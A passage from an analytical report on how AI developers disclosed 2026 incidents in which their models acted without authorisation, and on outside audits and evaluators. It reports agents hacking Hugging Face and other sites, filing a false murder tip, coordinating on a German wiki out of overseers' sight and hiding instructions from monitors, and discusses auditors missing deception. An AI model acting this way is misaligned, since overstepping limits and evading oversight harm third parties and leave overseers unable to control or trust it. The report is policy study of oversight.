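| OpenAI and Hugging Face | From 10 July | 20 July | By 21 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August | Meta, apparently |
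| Google's Gemini and three companies | May | About July | Unknown | September | Google, when the Wall Street Journal asked |
| OpenAI and a German wiki | From May | Weeks before 4 September | Unknown | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | August | 10 September | By 23 September | Unknown |
| Anthropic and the US State Department | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | Anthropic and US officials, the same day |
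| Anthropic and Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | The police |

### How long the disclosures took

The Hugging Face attack is the most fully documented of these incidents. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. OpenAI connected its own models to the attack the next day and said so publicly on 21 July.

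The disclosure was quick, but how quick depends on when OpenAI is considered to have known about the problem. One team there had noticed in late May, six weeks before the attack, that models were reaching the internet when they shouldn't. The managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant this was, so the people who could have acted on the warning apparently did not have it.

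Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It had found all three of its incidents by 24 July and told the affected organisations on 27 July, as Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to The State of AI, so they might never have found out if Anthropic had not told them.

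A Claude model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder, and the website's spam filter caught it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* gives the dates and reports that the police called the delay in disclosure "unacceptable". Most of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to telling the affected party | Discovery to public disclosure |
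|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 10 days | 1 day at most | 1 day |
| Anthropic's three organisations | About 3 months for the earliest | 3 days | 6 days |
| Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 11 days |
| US State Department | About 4 months for the May form | 1 to 2 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Gemini | About 2 months | Unknown | Nearly 2 months |
| Australian Medicare portal | 1 to 3 months | About a month | Unknown |

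In the first four cases, the developer took much longer to notice the incident than to report it. Fear of exposure can't speed up a report about an incident the developer hasn't noticed, although it can give the developer a reason to look for incidents.

The last two cases reflect less well on the developers. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before it finished investigating. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about the Gemini incident, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment. The incident happened in a test run by an outside lab, so the lab probably knew about it too.

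Meta's row is nearly empty. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents "months after the fact", but gives no dates for either company.

### Victims, journalists and the developers themselves

Anthropic's announcement of 30 July is the clearest case of a developer disclosing an incident first. OpenAI also volunteered, on 25 September, that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI did not consider any of these interactions a breach.

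Hugging Face is the clearest case of a victim speaking first. It had found the attack itself and had customers to warn. The Philadelphia police also spoke before Anthropic, but only by hours. Anthropic had already told them it planned to publish a report, and it did so later that day, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The police therefore can't have forced the disclosure, though they may have affected its timing and level of detail. Anthropic's report left out the names of the organisations involved, at the request of some of them.

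An evaluator can also be the first to disclose an incident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic acknowledged the incident at the end of August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The press and outside researchers mattered most in the case of the German wiki. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised AI activity. They found more than 15,000 edits on a little-used German site for programmers, where AI agents had been leaving each other messages. About half the agents had chosen names that suggested a link to OpenAI. The two shared their report with Reuters, and NDTV carried the Reuters story as *Rouge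 OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*.

Reuters added details about OpenAI's handling of the wiki incident that the researchers could not have found on the site. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said that attempts to widen the company's investigation had met internal resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false. It confirmed the incident soon afterwards, and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*, questioned the company's transparency because of the weeks of silence.

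CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after third parties made them public. One of these was an intrusion into RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages.

Journalists had help uncovering these incidents. Reuters had the researchers' evidence, as well as sources who knew what OpenAI had done with its own evidence. This fits the evidence on corporate fraud, which employees often know about first. A newspaper can ask a company a question that is awkward to leave unanswered. Google's case shows how much this can matter, since the company had said nothing for nearly two months. But we can't tell from these cases how often the press succeeds, because nobody can count the incidents that no journalist has asked about yet.

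### Why a late disclosure does not prove concealment

A late disclosure does not by itself prove concealment. The company may not have known about the incident, which explains most of the delay in Philadelphia. It may have wanted to finish its investigation first, which was OpenAI's reason in Australia. It may also have needed time to warn a victim before publicizing a weakness in the victim's systems. Showing concealment requires evidence that people at the company understood what had happened, expected outsiders to care, and kept quiet for that reason.

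The wiki case comes closest, since OpenAI does not seem to dispute that it knew about the activity and chose not to publish. It says this was because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI had a separate, established procedure for security incidents, which it followed in the Hugging Face case.

OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack, published nine days before the Reuters story, said that agents in training had sometimes left notes for one another in outside systems. A careful reader would have known that this sort of thing happened, but not that agents had filled someone else's website with thousands of messages, which is what most people would have wanted to know.

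The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts the distinction between a security breach and a research finding, but points out that OpenAI was wrong to suggest that no reporting standard existed, because the company had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports go to regulators, not the public, and the wiki incident fits neither category well.

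So the omission was deliberate, but the motive is in dispute. It was poor judgement if OpenAI sincerely thought the wiki was old news, and misreporting by omission if it kept quiet to avoid a second scandal in the same summer. Reuters' sources lean towards the second explanation, but they are anonymous and outsiders can't see the internal discussions.

### OpenAI's disclosure criteria

On 16 September, twelve days after the Reuters story, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets rules for deciding what to disclose. The rules cover misalignment whether or not it causes a security breach. OpenAI released six reports of earlier incidents with the framework.

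OpenAI says it aims to publish examples that provide useful evidence about how misalignment arises and whether safeguards work. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures, as models evade oversight* quotes the criteria, which include:

- new ways for models to act without authorisation, coordinate with each other or evade oversight
- failures that call an alignment method or a safeguard into question
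- behaviour that "challenges a claim in a published safety assessment".

The last criterion is the most relevant to misreporting because it commits the company to publishing evidence against its own earlier statements. The same criteria apply when an incident may affect a third party. On a plain reading, they would have covered the German wiki incident, in which models coordinated on a site they had no permission to use.

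Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide how to handle it. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), the company has six business days to publish a case that is ready for disclosure and twelve to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed deadline. Employees who think a case should be disclosed can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled.

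These deadlines would have made a big difference to when the public learned of the six incidents. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered several of them. It found one on 9 August, 38 days before publication, another on 9 July, 69 days before, and at least two on 25 May, 114 days before. If the twelve-day deadline had run from discovery, the public would have read about the May cases by about 10 June. OpenAI calls its earlier disclosures "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, and says it often waited until it had several to report together.

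The rules are weakest for the incidents that outsiders have most reason to want to know about quickly. Complex cases involving third parties will generally go on the track without a deadline, and OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack would have gone there. OpenAI may issue a short notice while it investigates, but it doesn't promise to. It also decides which track a case belongs on, so the rules rely on the company's judgement when its incentive to delay is strongest. The right of appeal helps only if senior leaders are more willing to publish than the people who first refused.

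Still, the rules are specific enough for a violation to be identifiable. If someone finds another wiki and OpenAI turns out to have known about it for months, the company can no longer say it had no standard for such cases.

### The backlog and the outside searchers

Unnamed sources told Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models got past monitors or safeguards, according to Mother Jones. The sources said that most of the incidents are not public and are not known to have caused tangible harm.

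This figure seems to include behaviour that the companies deliberately provoke in safety tests, and one model repeating the same trick a thousand times could presumably count as a thousand incidents, so it doesn't mean that tens of thousands of victims have yet to be told. Still, the published cases are a tiny selection, made by the companies. If the backlog were 20,000, OpenAI's six reports would be 0.03% of it. OpenAI says that the six do not indicate how often misalignment occurs or reflect the full range of severity.

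Outsiders can check the selection only where a model has left traces on the open internet. The wiki researchers did this, and so has the research lab Transluce. According to the Russian news site The Insider, Transluce recorded agents presumably connected with OpenAI trying and failing to carry out a crude attack on the US Education Department's website. The connection is uncertain because a website's records may suggest who sent a visitor without proving it. The developer can usually settle the question from its own logs, which outsiders can't see.

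If nearly all the incidents that outsiders find were already on a company's internal list, the companies are detecting incidents well but disclosing few. If hardly any were, their detection is poor. The wiki was on OpenAI's list, but one case isn't enough to establish a rate.

### Why disclosures rose after July

Fear of exposure is one possible reason for the increase. Suppose a company would lose $10 million in business by announcing an incident and $50 million if a newspaper revealed it. Silence then costs less on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 20%. That chance must have risen once researchers were searching the web and employees were talking to Reuters.

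The record doesn't fit well with the idea that developers disclose incidents mainly because they fear outsiders will find them. That fear should have made them quickest to disclose what outsiders could find. OpenAI said nothing about a wiki that anyone could read, then published cases in which models hid instructions in their own working summaries, which no outsider would have seen. Anthropic told two organisations about intrusions that those organisations had missed. A more general fear of leaks and subpoenas could explain some of this, since either can expose purely internal incidents.

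Wider internal searches explain the timing better. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement and found six affected runs. Anthropic then extended the search from cybersecurity tests to many other situations in which Claude could have reached the internet. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it first looked for cases as severe as those of the summer, found none, and then looked for milder ones. Anthropic found the visa forms and the police tip through this search. It would have had more to report that autumn even if its models' behaviour had not changed.

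The incidents may also have become more common. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked adequate controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected. An increase in incidents is plausible, but it can't fully explain a rise in disclosures after July, because many of the events happened earlier. Anthropic's began in April, the wiki activity and the Gemini test date from May, and the oldest of OpenAI's six cases dates from October 2025. To show whether incidents were increasing, a developer would have to apply the same search to each month's test runs and publish the rate.

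Some people suspect that developers disclosed the incidents for political reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed slowing AI development, with Altman's support, and frightening incidents strengthen the case for a slowdown. Chen said he hoped OpenAI's disclosures would "inform shared standards and regulations". Financial Express connects OpenAI's new openness to its delayed share sale.

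An interest in regulation is a poor explanation for most of the disclosures, though it might well affect how a company presents an incident. A company looking for alarming material had little reason to withhold the wiki story. Anthropic said that its October cases had "minimal real-world impact", which was unlikely to alarm legislators. Disclosure also brought OpenAI legal trouble. After the Hugging Face attack, fifteen states demanded that it preserve evidence, and an advocacy group sued it, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. OpenAI said the lawsuit was "completely without merit".

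These explanations can overlap, because one company's exposure prompted another's search. Hugging Face made a public statement on 16 July, OpenAI followed on 21 July, and Anthropic began looking for incidents of its own on 23 July. Anthropic's search was a more encouraging response than Amazon and Kairos gave to the first face-analysis audit. It is evidence that exposure can lead other developers to look for problems and report them. It is weaker evidence of deterrence, because Anthropic had not known about its incidents and so had not been deciding whether to hide them.

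### What governments expect developers to report

The US government took a firmer position on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its report. The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, said companies must notify affected parties and repair the harm, and called this "not optional". Aydogan (2026) points out in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force named no penalties.

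It is not clear that this created a legal duty. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, although one of its leaders is to build a reporting system, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Two days later its chairman, Jay Clayton, was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. A company that wants government contracts may comply anyway, but it can't work out what would happen if it didn't.

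State laws set reporting deadlines but cover few cases. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. All three use essentially the same narrow definition of an incident, and Fischer and Presta find that no case so far has clearly met it. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

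In November the task force reportedly urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents. The only source is Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a page on a software vendor's website, so the claim needs confirmation. The idea resembles Karnofsky's argument that companies report more honestly when unwelcome findings do them less harm. The protection would work best if it covered only incidents that a company reported promptly and before a journalist found them. Otherwise a developer could wait to see whether anyone noticed and still be protected.

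## What outside monitors can see, who pays them and what they may publish

Under incident-reporting rules, each company still finds and describes its own incidents. A monitor with access to the company's records could check those descriptions. The value of that check depends especially on what the monitor may see, who pays it and who can change its report before publication.

### Four levels of audit

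Brundage and colleagues divide audits of AI companies into four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between policies and paperwork | Any intentional concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
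| 2 | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | Hidden training runs, long-running concealment and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years | Everything inside every model, all relevant staff, and internal messages about safety | Most concealment and serious misrepresentation | Deception that tampers with the monitoring or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
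| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, computing hardware and sites inspected at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor is likely to uncover deliberate deception only at level 3 or above. At level 3, a company might still escape detection by tampering with the auditor's tools. Only level 4 auditors assume that a rich company is trying hard to cheat. A level 2 auditor can still check whether a company published only its favourable results, a common kind of misreporting, by rerunning some of the company's internal tests and reading its records.

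In January 2026, companies could get only level 1 audits. Brundage and colleagues expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, but thought levels 3 and 4 would take until at least 2027, even with heavy investment. For now, audits largely assume that the company is honest. They may deter carelessness, but a company planning to hide a bad result has little to fear from them. If hiding the result gained the company $100 million and an audit had a 2% chance of finding it, exposure would have to cost the company more than $5 billion to make hiding it unprofitable on average.

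A clean report from a weak audit could even help a dishonest company, because customers may not realise how little the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state their scope and level, which would help readers who know what the levels mean. They also say that at level 3 someone other than the company must pay the auditor. At level 2 they ask only for safeguards, such as several sources of income and a waiting period before staff move between auditor and company. The company can therefore still pay for the audits that are feasible soonest.

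Several contributors to the paper work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits. But the paper's admission that the cheapest audits can't detect lying is easier to believe because it doesn't help those organisations.

### Access to a model and access to a company

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, deal with a narrower subject, the testing of a single model. They split access into three parts:

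- Access to the model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of its internal calculations. White-box access opens all of them and lets the evaluator retrain the model.
- Information about the model, such as its training data, its safeguards and the company's own test results.
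- Time, which ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

An evaluator's access to a model and time to test it affect whether the evaluator can contradict the developer. Suppose a model does badly on a test of weapons knowledge. An evaluator with black-box access may not know whether the model lacks the knowledge, is refusing to share it or is deliberately underperforming. The model's written reasoning can help distinguish these, and retraining the model may bring out an ability that questions alone would miss. More time also helps prevent false alarms, because the evaluator can rerun a test that gave a surprising result before publishing that result.

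Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into three levels of access. They suggest the lowest for minor updates and the highest for models with a big jump in ability. The scale is meant to clarify the EU's code of practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Even the highest level is not equivalent to a top-level audit, because an evaluator could examine every number inside a model and still not know that the company had left an incident out of its reports or had a more dangerous model elsewhere.

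The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors can confirm a developer's work, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. Only the first two are checks on the developer, since an assessor who supplies expertise is closer to extra staff.

The Forum's suggestion to repeat tests whose results are surprising or close to a danger threshold is especially useful, because those are the tests where a company has the most to gain from a convenient error. But the Forum also says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and it describes developers as choosing when to bring them in and how deep they should go. It leaves funding and the rules for sharing findings to future work, so it doesn't settle who pays assessors or whether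 their results become public.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators could leak a company's methods or accidentally carry know-how from one company to another, but think secure interfaces, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms can probably deal with this. But the Forum's rule lets a developer with something to hide decide that the relevant information isn't necessary. Apollo Research (2026) argued in May that without deeper access, outsiders may soon find it hard to verify claims about whether companies can control their models. Apollo would gain from deeper access, but its argument is sound if models are getting better at noticing and gaming tests.

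### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation is an example of such terms in practice. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, to investigate the attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood reached an agreement with the company on 29 July and published their findings four weeks later. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms more openly than is usual.

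The agreement listed seven questions, mainly about which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, which was whether the test the models were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The question was reasonable, but its answer could shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

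The researchers agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. They gave the public a second account of what the models did, but they did not see OpenAI's report on the attack before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated the company's key findings. The advisers were working for OpenAI, so this is weaker reassurance than a check by someone who could publish a disagreement.

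OpenAI had planned for two days on its premises, but the researchers spent six there over three visits. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and read the models' unedited reasoning, which outsiders rarely see. But they couldn't run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using that model too.

At first the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and METR could trace only 3 of those to an agent in its transcripts. OpenAI searched more carefully and traced 6. OpenAI also took a larger sample, which suggested that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

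METR reported the gap as a limitation in its draft. OpenAI then invited the researchers back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, including some they had already seen. The final set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. OpenAI had earlier turned down a request for broader data because assembling it would take too long. It may have changed its mind simply to help, or because a published report that the investigators had seen under a third of the evidence would have looked bad. If it was the second reason, METR's right to describe the limits of its access was more useful than the access OpenAI first offered.

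METR could find the gap only because it had two sets of records to compare. An evaluator who received only the transcripts could not easily have known that most were missing.

### Who edited the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR report. It sent feedback or redactions four times between 2 and 24 August, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 direct extracts from the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

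To protect readers, METR states at the top that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. Such a statement is sensible because it lets a company protect a secret without letting it quietly remove a finding, provided that the evaluator is willing to complain.

Whether METR would be willing to publish a harsh report is harder to judge. It took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis. The credits had little use outside the investigation, so they weren't much of an inducement. A more serious problem is that METR depends on companies inviting it back. It says in a footnote that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from allowing such investigations, and that this "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions.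 The admission confirms that a monitor can soften its work even when it isn't paid.

Readers on the forum LessWrong were divided over the post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. One argued that the report "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact it and refuse access next time. Others criticized the small team and narrow questions, while one pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the researchers return for more data. The first critic is right about the incentives but goes too far in dismissing the result, because a report that OpenAI fully controlled probably would not have described its missing evidence in such detail.

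### Errors by monitors

Monitors make mistakes even when nobody pressures them. METR had too many transcripts to read in six days, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse them. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR also found that Sol's analyses tended to favour the agents in the transcripts. The researchers caught these problems but expect that others remain.

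Journalists and summaries can also introduce errors. Fortune reported that OpenAI had restricted the researchers to events between 7 and 13 July. Redwood's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), gives the same dates. The full report says that the period OpenAI allowed began on 26 June, although nearly all the evidence came from 7 to 13 July. This small error made OpenAI's terms look stricter than they were, and some of the LessWrong critics repeated it.

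A company's comments on a draft can correct a monitor's mistakes. OpenAI's search, for example, traced three messages that METR's had not. But a company can also use its comments to press for gentler wording. Brundage and colleagues would allow companies to correct facts but not to influence conclusions. In practice, correcting facts and influencing conclusions overlap, so it would help if monitors published the company's main objections along with their own replies.

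### What each monitor has to lose

An auditor that charges fees wants to be hired again. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors reported more honestly when the factory no longer chose or paid them. Non-profit evaluators may be able to work without fees, but they still need developers to give them access. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and gave each company a private report. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve the use of non-public evidence. This would let a company keep damaging evidence out of the public version, even if none did.

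Rules that let companies approve reviews before publication can mislead readers even when every published statement is true. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and companies approve all seven favourable reviews but only one unfavourable one. Of the eight reviews the public sees, 88% are favourable, compared with 70% of all the reviews written.

Epoch AI had a more direct conflict over FrontierMath, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch acknowledged in January 2025 that its contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until about the time OpenAI announced its o3 score, and that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it. Epoch said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch kept some back to test for this. Epoch later published a much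 lower score for o3, which suggests that the funding didn't stop it from reporting unfavorable results. But outsiders had read the December score without the information they needed about who had funded the test.

Watchdog groups generally have no contract with a developer to lose. They depend on donors, who may prefer to pay for evidence of a problem they already worry about, and on attention, which confident accusations attract. These pressures probably affect the groups' interpretations more than their facts. The Midas Project's accusations rested mostly on published documents, which readers can examine for themselves, unlike an evaluator's confidential evidence.

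### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can also put legal pressure on monitors. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to several non-profit groups that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. The subpoenas were part of its court battle with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company's restructuring. In October, Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI had demanded his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators and former OpenAI employees. The bill was still before the legislature when he received the demand.

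OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position in the case. He said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups and whether Musk was involved. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk did not fund them.

OpenAI's question about funding was fair, because a group secretly backed by a rival would deserve less trust, and Encode had chosen to take part in the case. But OpenAI didn't need a critic's messages about a safety bill to find out who paid the critic. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said the subpoena had also made it difficult for his group to get insurance, which is a serious problem for a small organisation whose work is accusing large companies.

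In Tsebelis's inspection game, if legal trouble doubled the cost of a check, the rate of misreporting would also double. The Midas Project kept criticising OpenAI after the subpoenas, and accused it of breaking its own rules the following February. There is no way to know how many other groups chose to criticise someone less likely to sue.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and OpenAI promised to match this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. The company argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it said it would let evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

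Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

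These are better terms than METR had at OpenAI in August. A team that stays can follow a problem from one document to the next, and it doesn't have to agree on seven questions beforehand. The right to dispute redactions is also valuable because readers can learn from a dispute that something important is missing. They can then assume the worst, as in Milgrom's model, so the company has a reason to redact less.

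The exclusion of legally privileged material could matter more than it seems, because a company's communications with its lawyers are often privileged. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI's legal advisers were among those who resisted a wider investigation of its agents' activity. OpenAI denied this. An embedded team under Anthropic's terms might never see an argument like that.

Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the second tier see less than METR but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit specialising in biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

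SecureBio, the specialist reviewer for weapons capability, needs Anthropic's approval to speak. This is awkward because weapons capability is one of the areas where Karnofsky described pressure for a reassuring result. Some secrecy is justified, since a careless review could help someone build a weapon, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom later. Meanwhile, Anthropic could commit to publishing SecureBio's overall conclusion, whatever it is, and withhold only the dangerous details.

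*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued in September that it was not, because METR was too small, its staff had close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic could withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR discloses these ties and says that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff. The October terms weaken Gyges's case on publication but leave the other objections largely intact. Anthropic still chose the evaluator. METR refuses payment for independent assessments, which reduces the financial conflict but doesn't make its access harder to revoke.

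OpenAI's promise is harder to assess without comparable terms. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, and that Anthropic had since become more open in negotiations. In a proposal on 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

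### The White House accord and state audit laws

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so breaking the pledge would mainly hurt a company's reputation. The phrase "partner with" also allows a company to choose and pay its own auditor.

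Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes going further. Each developer would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's tests and risk reports. Governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they had funding. Outside funding would address evaluators' dependence on the developers they review for pay, but if each developer still picked its own evaluator from the qualified list, lenient evaluators would be more likely to be chosen.

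California's two auditor laws of 2026, AB 1405 and SB 813, provide for a registry of auditors and for independent verification bodies. They can help buyers recognise a competent auditor, but audits remain optional, and a company that requests one has little reason to choose the strictest body. Brundage and colleagues suggest a remedy from American accounting, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that inspects audits and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, so that an auditor who is lenient to please one client would risk losing all of them.

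Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so covered developers won't be able to simply decline them. Yearly audits also let outsiders see whether the same fault keeps recurring. But requiring audits doesn't ensure that auditors are honest, as happened in Gujarat when factories chose and paid their own. Illinois could guard against this with random rechecks like those tried in Gujarat.
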